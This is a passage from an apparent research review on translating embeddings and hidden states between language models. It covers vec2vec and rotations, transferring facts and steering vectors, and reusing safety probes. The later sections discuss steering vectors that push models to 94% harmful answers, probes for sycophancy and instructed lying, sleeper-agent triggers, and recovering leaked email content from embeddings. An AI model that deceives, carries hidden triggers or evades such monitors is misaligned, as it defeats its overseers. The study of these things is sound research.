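Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on five embedding models: GTR, Granite, GTE, E5 and Stella. They trained it on passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. Each model embedded a million passages, with no overlap between models. GTE, E5 and Stella share a design based on BERT, and their embeddings were already compatible. Without translation, the right match among 8,192 candidates came first at least 99% of the time. So only 14 of the 20 possible translations really test vec2vec. In those, it put the right match first 82 to 100% of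 the time, with average cosine similarities between 0.74 and 0.87.

The cosine similarities are much less informative than they look. The table includes an optimal transport baseline, which matches two whole sets of embeddings at once and had the advantage that both sets came from the same texts. It also includes CLIP, which was trained on captioned images but is used here only on text.

| Translation | Method | Average cosine | Right match first | Average rank of right match |
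|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | vec2vec | 0.83 | 84% | 3 |
| GTR to E5 | Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0% | 3,888 |
| CLIP to Granite | vec2vec | 0.74 | 72% | 4 |
| CLIP to GTE | vec2vec | 0.75 | 0% | 2,679 |

A random order would give an average rank of about 4,096, so two of these four translations had lost most of what distinguishes one passage from another. Their cosines were high because a model's embeddings often share a large component. If every embedding has a cosine of 0.83 with the average direction, a map that always outputs that direction will score 0.83 without using its input. According to Dar, the average vector accounts for about 30 to 70% of the length of the embeddings in these models. A translation can also preserve the distinctions between passages despite a low cosine. When vec2vec translated GTE embeddings into those of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model, the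 average cosine was only 0.50, but the right match came first among 1,024 candidates 92% of the time.

Unfamiliar text separates the two measures even further. Jha and colleagues applied the same maps, without further training, to tweets and to hospital records.

| Translation | Right match first, Wikipedia | Tweets | Hospital records | Cosine, Wikipedia | Cosine, hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
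| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 100% | 56% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 95% | 12% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% | 0.83 | 0.82 |

From GTR to E5, accuracy fell from 84% on Wikipedia passages to 1% on hospital records, while the cosine similarity fell by only 0.01. The tweets were an easier test, with 800 candidates instead of 8,192. Hospital records probably also resemble each other more than Wikipedia passages do, so finding the right one requires finer detail. But translation from GTE to E5 also removed details that both models represent in compatible ways. The two models' embeddings of hospital records matched 98% of the time without translation and only 54% after it.

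### Recovering facts about the documents

Jha and colleagues also tried to read specific facts from the translated embeddings. They embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with the receiving model and checked whether at least one of the ten nearest to each translated hospital record applied to the patient. This succeeded for 9 to 36% of records when the two models had different designs, compared with 3 to 20% without translation and 76 to 100% when one model embedded both the records and the descriptions. Some information about diseases survived translation, but most was lost or could not be read this way. Jha and colleagues point out that the training passages never mentioned some of the conditions, such as alveolar periostitis.

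A similar test on tweets, with 19 topics, is less informative. The translated embeddings gave a correct topic 24 to 38% of the time, but the models' own embeddings did so only 24 to 34% of the time, so the results don't show whether the translation was perfect or merely good.

In the most ambitious attempt, Jha and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text itself. They translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and passed them to a program that generates text to match an embedding. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction revealed any information about the original. For the best pair of models, it judged that 80% did. One email to John about trades for a particular date came back as "future transactions may await John G", which kept the name and general subject but lost the date. An expense report awaiting approval came back as an expense statement with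 a garbled date.

A name and a subject may be enough to harm someone whose emails have leaked. But "any information" is a weak test of whether meaning is preserved. The judge should also evaluate reconstructions paired with the wrong emails, since messages from one company often share names and subjects.

### A rotation does better

vec2vec is also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained it from 15 random starts on a pair of unrelated models, only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. For their main results, they chose the best of several starts. A thief without paired data couldn't check which run had worked. Conneau and colleagues had the same problem with words, and chose the run with the highest average cosine between words and their supposed translations, which tracked accuracy well in their case.

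Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, reran vec2vec on ten pairs from the same five models and averaged over all runs instead of choosing the best. They measured the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the right one does, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for guessing. This share averaged 0.41, and five of the ten pairs were at or near chance. Unstable training is a more likely cause of the failures than the smaller amount of data. They used 250,000 passages per model instead of a million, but in one of the original experiments vec2vec reached 81% accuracy even when one of the two models supplied only 50,000 embeddings.

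A simpler method doesn't have this problem. mini-vec2vec, which Dar developed, uses no discriminators and works in five steps.

1. Subtract each model's average embedding and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, and pair up the two sets of cluster centres so that the similarities among them agree as closely as possible. Repeat this 30 times, since any one attempt may go wrong.
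3. Use the paired centres as anchors for relative representations. Pair each of A's embeddings with the average of the 50 embeddings from B whose descriptions are most similar.
4. Calculate a Procrustes fit from these approximate pairs.
5. Apply the rotation, find new neighbours, and fit again, many times over.

The cluster centres solve the problem of having no text in common. If two collections both contain many passages about football, each will have a football cluster, even if they share none of those passages.

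Dar used about 26,000 passages per model. In all 20 translations, the right match ranked first at least 96% of the time, and its average rank was 1.10 or better. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The average cosine similarities were only 0.49 to 0.71, largely because Dar had removed the average vector, which inflates these scores.

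mini-vec2vec averages several rotations, so its final map isn't exactly a rotation. But Schnaus and colleagues used a strict rotation and matched the ten pairs of models almost perfectly, with a share of 0.0002 or less for every pair. They also confirmed that mini-vec2vec usually works, though on one pair, GTR to GTE, some runs were much worse than others. For text embedding models of this kind, a rotation between centred embeddings therefore preserves enough to identify a passage among thousands. This is strong support for the view that such models share most of their geometry, at least on passages from the collection used to fit the rotation.

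Pair-free methods also work on other kinds of data, with mixed success. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses mini-vec2vec to match brain recordings from different people. Ramidi and Scharp describe work that aligned speech embeddings with text embeddings without pairs, though less accurately than methods that used pairs.

### Matching images and text without pairs

Images and text are harder to map between, because their embedding spaces share mainly their broad layout. Schnaus and colleagues developed GeoWarP for this case. It starts by matching cluster centres, as mini-vec2vec does, but searches more thoroughly for the best pairing. It then alternates between matching individual vectors one to one and refitting the rotation. The researchers tested it with seven vision models and three language models, using COCO photographs and captions chosen so that no caption belonged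 to any of the photographs.

On average, 15.4% of the wrong candidates came closer than the right one, compared with 22.3% for mini-vec2vec and about 50% for vec2vec. That is far better than guessing but a long way from translating individual pictures. The test used 40,504 photographs, so about 6,200 wrong candidates came ahead of the right one on average, compared with about 24 for CLIP, which, unlike these methods, learned from pairs.

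Mapping preserved broad categories better. When Schnaus and colleagues mapped CIFAR10 photographs into a language model's space and chose the nearest class name, they classified 47% correctly on average, compared with 10% by guessing. The method also worked when the photographs came from COCO and the captions from a different collection, so it was not just rediscovering hidden pairs. In that test, though, the share of wrong candidates that were closer than the correct one rose to 0.236.

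One experiment tested how much detail translation preserves by using translated captions to control an image generator trained without text. A separate program then answered questions about the images, such as whether they showed what the caption mentioned.

| Source of the image | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Generated, arbitrary map | 24% |
| Generated, GeoWarP without pairs | 59% |
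| Generated, GeoWarP with 100 pairs | 69% |
| The real photograph | 87% |

The images made without pairs usually showed the right kind of scene but often missed finer details. Some of the difference from real photographs may come from the generator, which was trained on different images. But the improvement with 100 pairs must come from the map, because nothing else changed.

A few known pairs generally help a lot. With 20 pairs, GeoWarP did at least as well as five of seven other methods did with 1,000. One of the seven, ASIF, applies relative representations directly to images and captions.

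Schnaus and colleagues also tried to match other kinds of data, from brain scans to galaxies. Of 14 combinations, four aligned well. Six were close to chance, including images of galaxies with their spectra and tissue samples with CT scans. The similarity of the two spaces, measured by CKA, explained 69% of the variation in success, and CKA was 0.25 or lower in all six failures. However, calculating CKA requires paired data, and they acknowledge that no method can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

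In one of the partial successes, GeoWarP was applied to two kinds of measurement on cells from four laboratory cell lines, one recording which genes were active and the other which parts of the DNA were accessible. In a typical run, it separated all four cell lines cleanly but matched two of them to each other, the same error as exchanging dog and wolf. Someone without labels would have seen only four neat groups.

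### Names, numbers and negation

A translation can easily pass the test of finding the right passage among thousands without preserving details, because the wrong candidates are mostly about other subjects. If a translation kept the subject of a passage but lost every date in it, the right passage would usually still rank first.

A rough calculation shows how much harder the finer test is. When Dar translated Granite embeddings into GTR's space, their average cosine with the correct GTR vectors was 0.57. Suppose the rest of each translated vector is error, spread evenly over the 768 dimensions. An unrelated passage's cosine with the translated vector will then typically be within about 0.04 of 0, so the right passage is easy to pick out. Now suppose a candidate is the same sentence with one date changed, and its embedding has a cosine of 0.98 with the original's. Without the error, the right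 sentence's cosine with the translated vector would be higher by only 0.57 × 0.02, or about 0.011, and the error typically shifts that difference by 0.006. The right sentence still has the higher cosine about 97% of the time.

But this depends on where the error lies. If it is spread over only 100 directions, including the one that separates the two dates, the figure falls to about 76%. If the map loses that direction, the choice becomes a guess, though the average cosine and the match among unrelated passages would not change much.

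A map between embedding spaces also can't preserve information that the original embedding lacks. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested whether five embedding models place an English sentence closer to a correct Greek translation than to a faulty one. These are the results for one model.

| Error in the Greek sentence | Correct translation closer |
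|---|---|
| Dates and times | 99% |
| Names | 98% |
| Numbers | 97% |
| Units and currencies | 76% |
| Tense and aspect | 61% |
| Pronouns and what they refer to | 60% |

Guessing would give 50%. All five models had difficulty with tense and pronouns. *ALEE* (2026), a similar test in many languages, found negation the easiest change to detect. Models did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom or replaced a word with its opposite or a more general term, and no model was perfect. Negation also seems to have a fairly regular effect on embeddings. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) found that a transformation learned from negated sentences in one language carried over to other languages more reliably than one for politeness did. The paper measured this with cosine similarity, which may make the result look better than it is.

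These studies tested embedding models, not maps between them, so they only set an upper limit on what a map could preserve. Names, numbers and negation are usually present in the embeddings, so a good map could preserve them. Information about tense and pronouns is weak even before translation. There is much less evidence about the maps themselves, mainly the Enron examples, where a name survived and dates did not, and the generated images, which often lacked details from their captions.

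A direct test would combine the two kinds of study. For each of several thousand sentences, researchers would write a paraphrase and several edited copies, each changing one thing, such as a name, a number, a negation or who did what to whom. They would embed the paraphrase with model A, translate that embedding into model B's space, and check whether it lies closer to B's embedding of the original sentence or of an edited copy. Using a paraphrase prevents a model from succeeding just by matching identical wording.

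Each model would also have to do the same task without translation. If A and B both score 97% when a number changes, and the translated embeddings score 95%, the map preserves numbers. If the translated embeddings score 60%, the map has lost most of that information, however high its average cosine similarity. The researchers should fit the map on ordinary text that excludes the test sentences, and repeat the test on an unfamiliar subject such as medicine, where vec2vec's match rates fell furthest.

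## Whether one language model can use another's internal states

An embedding is a model's final output, so a translated embedding only has to have the right position in the second model's embedding space. A hidden state is an intermediate result. If we insert a translated hidden state into a second language model, the remaining layers compute with it, and what the model writes next depends on whether they can use it. Murphy and Brostow ran a test of this kind when they made a vision model describe an elephant in place of a dog. Other researchers have run such tests with facts, steering vectors, features and ways of reasoning.

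### Replacing Germany with France

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translated hidden states can carry simple facts. As in stitching, one model, the sender, supplies a hidden state, and another, the receiver, continues from it. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", the receiver normally continues with "Berlin". The researchers took the sender's hidden state at the word "France", translated it, and put it in place of the receiver's hidden state at "Germany". The receiver then continued with "Paris".

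The experiment builds on earlier research into how a single model recalls facts. The early and middle layers gather information about the subject in the hidden state at its last token, and later layers use that hidden state to look up the answer in the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues translate only the hidden state and leave the receiver's later layers to retrieve the answer.

They fit the map in four steps, without changing either model's weights.

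1. Collect both models' keys for fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall correctly.
2. Subtract each model's average key, μ_A for the sender and μ_B for the receiver.
3. Use a Procrustes fit to find the rotation R that best lines up the two sets of centred keys.
4. Set the scale s to the total size of the receiver's centred keys divided by that of the sender's.

A new key z_A from the sender then becomes

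ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A).

If the sender's hidden states are longer than the receiver's, R also has to drop some directions.

The test covered 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals of countries and authors of books. The 12 models came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. Cheng and colleagues formed 20 sender-receiver pairs from these models, and for each pair they used only facts that both models could recall. They split the facts by subject, so a country used to fit the map never appeared in the test. They chose the layers for the swap using a separate validation set. A swap counted as a success only if the receiver gave the sender's answer, not if it merely stopped saying "Berlin".

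### How often the swap works

The median success rate was 41%, and all 20 pairs fell between 34% and 46%. Controls such as random rotations and rotations fitted on shuffled pairs never succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

When Cheng and colleagues swapped in the receiver's own hidden state for "France", the median success rate was 55%, so even a perfect translation would not have reached 100%. The swap replaces one vector at one layer, and later words in the sentence may already have picked up information about Germany from earlier layers. The translated state was about three quarters as effective as the receiver's own.

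Whether the two models came from the same family made little difference. The median was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the eleven pairs across families, and the best result came from sending GLM-4-9B's states to Llama-3.1-8B. All the models share a general design, and probably much of their training text, so these results don't show that very different networks would do as well.

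Cheng and colleagues also compared the rotation with six other maps. The table shows in how many of the 20 pairs each map did significantly better or worse than the rotation.

| Map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map (ridge regression), output rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after giving all directions equal spread | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Linear map (ridge regression) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
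| Small non-linear network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with the least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Much of the difference seems to come from the length of the translated vectors. Suppose both models' vectors have the same number of entries, and let c be the overall cosine between the rotated sender keys and the receiver's keys. The scale that minimises the squared error is then c times s. If c is 0.6, the least-squares map shrinks every key to 60% of its proper distance from the average, because guessing closer to the average reduces the expected error when the direction is uncertain. This helps predict the receiver's vector but leaves the later layers with a weak signal. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, shrinks its outputs for similar reasons. With its outputs rescaled, it did worse than the rotation in 3 pairs rather than 11.

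Even after this correction, a general linear map rarely worked better than a rotation, so for these keys a rotation transfers nearly everything that a linear map can. The comparison also shows that the map with the smallest error on the vectors does not always work best inside the model.

### Chains, fewer dimensions and facts the receiver cannot recall

Translating from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of translating directly from A to C. We would expect this if the fitted rotations describe a structure that all the models share. If each rotation had its own unrelated errors, we would expect the errors to add up over the two steps.

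Cheng and colleagues also reduced each model's keys to the 256 directions in which they varied most, out of the thousands in a typical hidden state. A rotation between these smaller spaces kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. So most of what the receiver used was in the broad structure of the keys, which fits the evidence that models agree best on broad distinctions. But accuracy fell by about a quarter, which suggests that lower-variance directions matter too.

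The last experiment concerned what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, which are facts a model has stored but fails to recall when asked. Translated keys from another model recovered 18% of them. Control methods recovered 1.1% or less, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that forming a poor key can keep a model from recalling a fact stored in its weights.

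### Where the answer comes from

Alternatively, the translated state may already contain the answer. When the sender processes "France" in "The capital of France", it already has the words that specify the fact, and it may have started to retrieve "Paris". The receiver could then read "Paris" from the translated vector without looking anything up. Random rotations don't rule this out, because they would scramble an answer as thoroughly as a lookup key.

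The choice of early and middle layers makes this less likely, but researchers could check directly by taking the sender's state from a sentence about the language spoken in France and inserting it into the receiver's sentence about a capital. If the receiver still answered "Paris", it must have used the state as a key. The distinction matters most for the dark memories, because an answer supplied by the sender would not be evidence of what the receiver had stored.

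In either case, the main result is strong evidence that a translated state can have the right effect in another model. It covers one hidden state at a time, facts that both models know, and layers chosen because they worked well on similar facts. A translation can also succeed if it preserves only enough information to distinguish France from other subjects. It might lose much else that the sender had encoded about France, and the other model could still name the capital correctly.

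The experiment supports the view that the models share an arrangement of subjects that a simple map can line up. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, goes much further, taking the experiment to mean that networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that AI companies are paying to create nearly the same system again and again. But a general rotation mixes all the coordinates, so a single neuron in one model corresponds to a combination of many in the other. The experiment also cannot show convergence, because it didn't measure whether newer or larger models were more alike.

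### Steering vectors

A steering vector for happiness is typically the average difference between a model's hidden states for happy and unhappy texts. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) translated such vectors between three chat models: Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They used least squares to fit an unrestricted linear map between two models' hidden states for the same texts, and tested 11 concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and fear.

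Their main results may overstate how well the vectors translate, because they fitted the map on the same happy and unhappy, or harmful and harmless, texts that defined the steering vector. Qwen2's vector for harmfulness raised the share of harmful answers from Llama2 from 0% to 96%, exactly as Llama2's own vector did. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, and the sender's hidden states for them are linearly independent, a least-squares map fits every text exactly. It then turns the sender's average difference between the two kinds of text into the receiver's, so the "translated" vector is the receiver's own. This would happen even if the two models had nothing in common. With more texts the fit is no longer exact, but the map is still fitted to examples of the concept it is meant to translate.

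Huang and colleagues also fitted the map on texts about a different concept, which is a much better test. The table shows results for the four concepts they tested only on free-form answers, averaged over the six sender-receiver pairs. For the other seven concepts, they also measured how often the model chose the matching option in questions with two options.

| Measure | No steering | Receiver's own vector | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
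|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
| Happiness (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Use of gendered terms (lower is better) | 78% | 47% | 51% | 42% |

When the map was fitted on another concept, the harmfulness and happiness vectors kept some of their effect, and the fear vector kept very little. Scores for gender bias were slightly better than with the receiver's own vector, though counting words such as "women" is a crude test of fairness. Individual results varied widely around the averages. Qwen2's harmfulness vector still produced 94% harmful answers in Llama2, while Llama3.1's produced 36%.

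Across all 11 concepts, translated vectors did no better than leaving the model alone in 22 of 108 comparisons, up from 12. So some directions transfer through a map fitted without examples of the concept, but much less reliably than the main results suggest. A rotation fitted on ordinary text might do better, since it is less prone to overfitting.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues took a harmfulness vector from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 and translated it for the 7-billion-parameter version. The small model gave harmful answers at most 54% of the time when steered with its own vector, but the larger model did so 88% of the time when steered with the translated one. A vector from a small model can therefore affect a larger model more strongly than it affects the small one. But the map used to translate it was again learned from texts about the same concept.

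### Features and directions across training runs

Two copies of one model, trained from different random starts, should be the easiest case. McCann found that a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m works on another copy only after a rotation, and even then its features respond to rather different inputs. Before the rotation, at most 8% of features had activity that correlated above 0.5 between the two copies on the same text. After it, 15% to 51% did, depending on the layer.

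The results were similar in a much smaller network that McCann trained to check whether brackets match. The average correlation after rotation was between 0.27 and 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 when the features were applied to the network they came from. McCann concludes that the rotation explains most of the difference between copies and that a smaller, non-rotational part remains. That part is substantial for individual features, so someone who moved a feature labelled "dog" to another copy would have to check that it still responded to dogs.

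Another of McCann's results doesn't fit well with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each copy of Pythia, at least 99% of the features in the middle layers pointed in a similar direction to some feature from the other copy, with no rotation applied. The average cosine of the best match was above 0.9. If the two copies' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.2. The autoencoders may have matched because they began from the same random weights and stayed close to them, which could be tested. Even if so, McCann's conclusion that matching directions are poor evidence of matching features would still hold.

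McCann also took steering vectors from one copy of Pythia and added them to another without rotating them into the second copy's coordinates. The vectors changed the second copy's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the first's. Even a vector in the wrong coordinates can therefore have a large effect, so researchers have to find the intended change in behaviour to show that a direction has transferred.

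Coordinates also move as a single model trains. McCann compared an early checkpoint of Pythia with the finished model. The early model's sparse autoencoder explained 91% of the variance in the early model's hidden states. On the finished model's hidden states, it did worse than guessing their average, but it explained 73% of the variance after a rotation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports a similar shift in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. After further training with reinforcement learning, a simple probe could still distinguish reasoning tasks from factual recall, but the direction separating them had turned substantially, especially in the middle layers. A map may therefore need refitting whenever a developer updates either model.

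These are small models. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of McCann's work, notes that the rotation account is untested on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

### Switching on step-by-step reasoning

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to move a capability between models of different sizes. They ran a sender on a set of questions twice, once with a prompt asking for the answer alone and once with a prompt encouraging step-by-step reasoning. The average difference between the two runs' hidden states, or in some cases their main direction of variation, gave a "reasoning" direction at each layer. They then fitted a linear map between the most important directions of the two models, translated the reasoning direction, and added it to the receiver's hidden states while it answered new questions.

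The natural baseline is to ask the receiver itself to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Receiver | Sender | Asked for the answer only | With translated direction | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% |
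| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

The translated direction helped about as much as the prompt in several cases. The gains were usually larger when the sender was the smaller model. Gemma-2-2B gained little from either the direction or the prompt, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method can bring out an ability the receiver already has but can't add a new one. The effect was less consistent on harder problems. The direction raised Qwen1.5-7B's score on the MATH benchmark only from 8.0% to 10.1%, while the prompt raised it to 17.9%.

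They also transferred the difference between a base model and its fully trained version. The direction from Qwen3-4B raised the base version of Qwen3-14B from 61.1% to 71.3% on one mathematics test. The fully trained Qwen3-14B scored 67.8%, but this baseline probably understates what the larger model can do, because the fully trained Qwen3-4B scored 75.6%.

Steering adds the same vector to the hidden states for every question, so the vector cannot contain the steps for solving any particular one. It works more like a switch that turns reasoning on. After steering, the models began their answers with a narrower range of words and wrote longer ones, as we would expect if the vector only triggered reasoning and the models worked out the steps themselves. These experiments show that a trigger for reasoning can transfer between models, but they do not settle whether the results of reasoning can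 transfer too.

### Agreement before the decision and after it

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Usama and Chang, provides the main evidence against transferring reasoning. They tested 14 language models, and later two larger ones, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models' representations was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.4 in 89 of 91 pairs of models.

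Usama and Chang conclude that different models represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. This fits *Plato's Key*, in which Cheng and colleagues translated the representation of a subject and left the remaining computation to the receiving model's later layers. If Usama and Chang are right, translation should become harder in the layers where a model computes its answer.

In another of the paper's tests, a probe trained to predict one model's correctness from its hidden states predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 62.9%, so the transferred probe gained only about three percentage points. The paper's description of this test mentions no translation map, even though the models' hidden states differ in length. Without a map, the coordinates of separately trained models may be unrelated, so the result is weak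 evidence of how well a translated probe would work.

In a third experiment, Usama and Chang removed the part of the hidden states that the correctness probe relied on. This changed only 1.5% of answers on problems that all 14 models had solved, but there were just five such problems. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, it changed 5.5%. They take this as evidence that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

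A simpler explanation is that the probe, which finds information about whether a model will be right, may detect little more than how hard the question looks. Removing that information needn't affect the answer. A simple two-way probe also reads only one direction, so the test leaves nearly all of the hidden state in place. Removing or replacing information about the answer itself, as Cheng and colleagues did for facts, would better test whether models use what they share.

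#### How reliable the CKA values are

Usama and Chang also found that models' hidden states were more alike on problems most of the models failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). But each group had only about 200 problems and the hidden states have thousands of dimensions, conditions in which CKA is biased upwards, as explained in the section on similarity scores. In the worst case, unrelated vectors with 3,000 dimensions would score about 0.94 on 200 inputs. Real hidden states vary in far fewer directions, so the chance level is lower, but without a shuffled baseline we can't tell how much of either score reflects real similarity.

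The difference between hard and easy problems may still be real. Neighbour overlap, which has much less bias, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). In a separate test on four base models, the easy group scored lower even though it was smaller, which should have inflated its score. In mathematics, however, models were more alike on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test.

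Upward bias cannot explain the low score of 0.274 after the decision. But elsewhere the paper reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. The two figures are hard to reconcile, although they may cover different layers because the decision point varies between models. The decision point is also uncertain, because it depends on when a weak probe first beats chance.

Even if the 0.274 is right, translation may still be possible, since a linear map can correct for the stretching or noise that may lower CKA. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under the conditions described earlier, the last hidden layers of models with identical predictions differ only by a linear map. Murphy and Brostow also found high similarity between model families in late layers, although they compared the directions that make words more likely.

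The most important limitation is that Usama and Chang studied reasoning using each model's hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A model that solves a mathematics problem step by step does much of the work while writing its solution. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models represent the intermediate steps in similar ways.

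### A test for reasoning

To show that reasoning can move between models, researchers would have to translate an intermediate result and see whether the receiver continues from it. Suppose the receiver is working out (3 + 4) × 5 and the sender (3 + 6) × 2. After both models finish the addition, the researchers replace the receiver's hidden state with a translation of the sender's. An answer of 45 would suggest that the receiver used the sender's sum, 18 that it also used the sender's multiplier, and 35 that it used neither.

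| Receiver's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 35 | The receiver ignored the translated state |
| 18 | The sender's final answer came across with the state |
| 45 | The receiver took the sender's 9 and multiplied it by its own 5 |

Only the last result would show that the receiver used the sender's intermediate step, because 45 is not the answer to either original problem. This also avoids the ambiguity in the France experiment, where a key and a leaked answer would both produce "Paris".

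Researchers should compare the success rate with the same native baseline that Cheng and colleagues used. If the receiver's own state for 9 produces 45 in 60% of swaps and the translated state does in 50%, the translation has kept most of the usable information. If the native swap hardly ever works, the researchers have picked the wrong token or layer, and the test doesn't measure translation. They should fit the map on ordinary text without arithmetic, choose the layers using problems that aren't in the test, and include test numbers and operations that they didn't use for either step.

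A number is simple to transfer, and a model could represent 9 in the same way whether it had calculated it or read it. A second test should therefore transfer the remaining steps of the calculation. Both models could hold the same intermediate number, with the sender about to square it, for example, and the receiver about to double it. If the translated state makes the receiver square the number instead, the state has carried part of the procedure.

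The hardest test would use problems whose first half the sender can solve and the receiver can't. Researchers would translate the sender's hidden states from partway through its solution and give them to the receiver without the written steps. They would then compare the receiver's accuracy with its accuracy when given no help, shuffled states, or the sender's steps as ordinary text. If the translated states helped nearly as much as the text, across several model families and kinds of problem, that would be good evidence that one model can continue another's reasoning. If they helped only with facts and single numbers, Usama and Chang's distinction between representing a problem and solving it would look much stronger.

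## What translation between networks can and cannot do for oversight

Developers who monitor a language model through its hidden states have to rebuild their tools when a new model replaces it. Translation could save some of that work by carrying over four kinds of tool: probes that detect harm or deception, sets of labelled features, systems that describe hidden states in words, and steering vectors that correct bad behaviour. Each kind requires something different from a translation, and the fair comparison for a translated tool is one built directly for the new model.

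### Reusing a probe

A probe requires the least from the map because it reads a single direction. Along that direction, the map only has to keep inputs with the property the probe detects apart from inputs without it. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the chance that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

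In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 600 ordinary sentences and used it to translate probes. The probes that translated best were the difference between the average hidden state when the probed property was present and the average when it was absent. One of their tests was XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

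The first three rows of the table come from their study. The last two come from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which used relative representations instead of fitting a map.

| Property the probe detects | Translated probe | Target model's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The statement is true (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
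| The model will change its answer to suit the user | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| The model's reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| The model's reply is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Translation worked best for detecting harmful requests, since harmfulness is a property of the text that both models read. It worked less well for sycophancy, a model's own tendency to change its answer to suit the user. With probes trained by logistic regression, the sycophancy score fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models gave in to the user on different prompts. Their agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, so a probe trained to predict when one model gives in was partly predicting that model's behaviour instead of the other's.

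Deception is more like sycophancy than like a harmful request, because it depends on what the model knows as well as what it writes. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained deception probes on three small models from different families, using 24 facts and prompts that told the models to lie. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.93 on lies from another family. The average was 0.82 when the kind of prompt also changed, from role play to a bluffing game or the reverse. Changing only the kind of prompt, within one family, gave 0.87, so changing the model as well lowered the average by only 0.05.

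But the lying prompts were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma couldn't tell whether the probe had been detecting prompt length or the padding had disrupted Phi-3.

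No one appears to have published a test of a translated probe on a model that deceives without being told to. The nearest evidence concerns "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) notes that in earlier work at Anthropic, a direction that detected the trigger worked across sleeper agents with the same base model but not across base models. We would expect that failure without a translation map, however much the models share.

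Translating a probe may also save less work than it seems to. In Alpman and Altun's main tests, a new probe did as well as the translated one after training on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the target model, depending on the task. Where labels are easy to collect, retraining is the better choice. Translation would be most valuable for properties that people can't label in the new model, but without those labels they can't check whether the translation worked.

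### Carrying over labelled features

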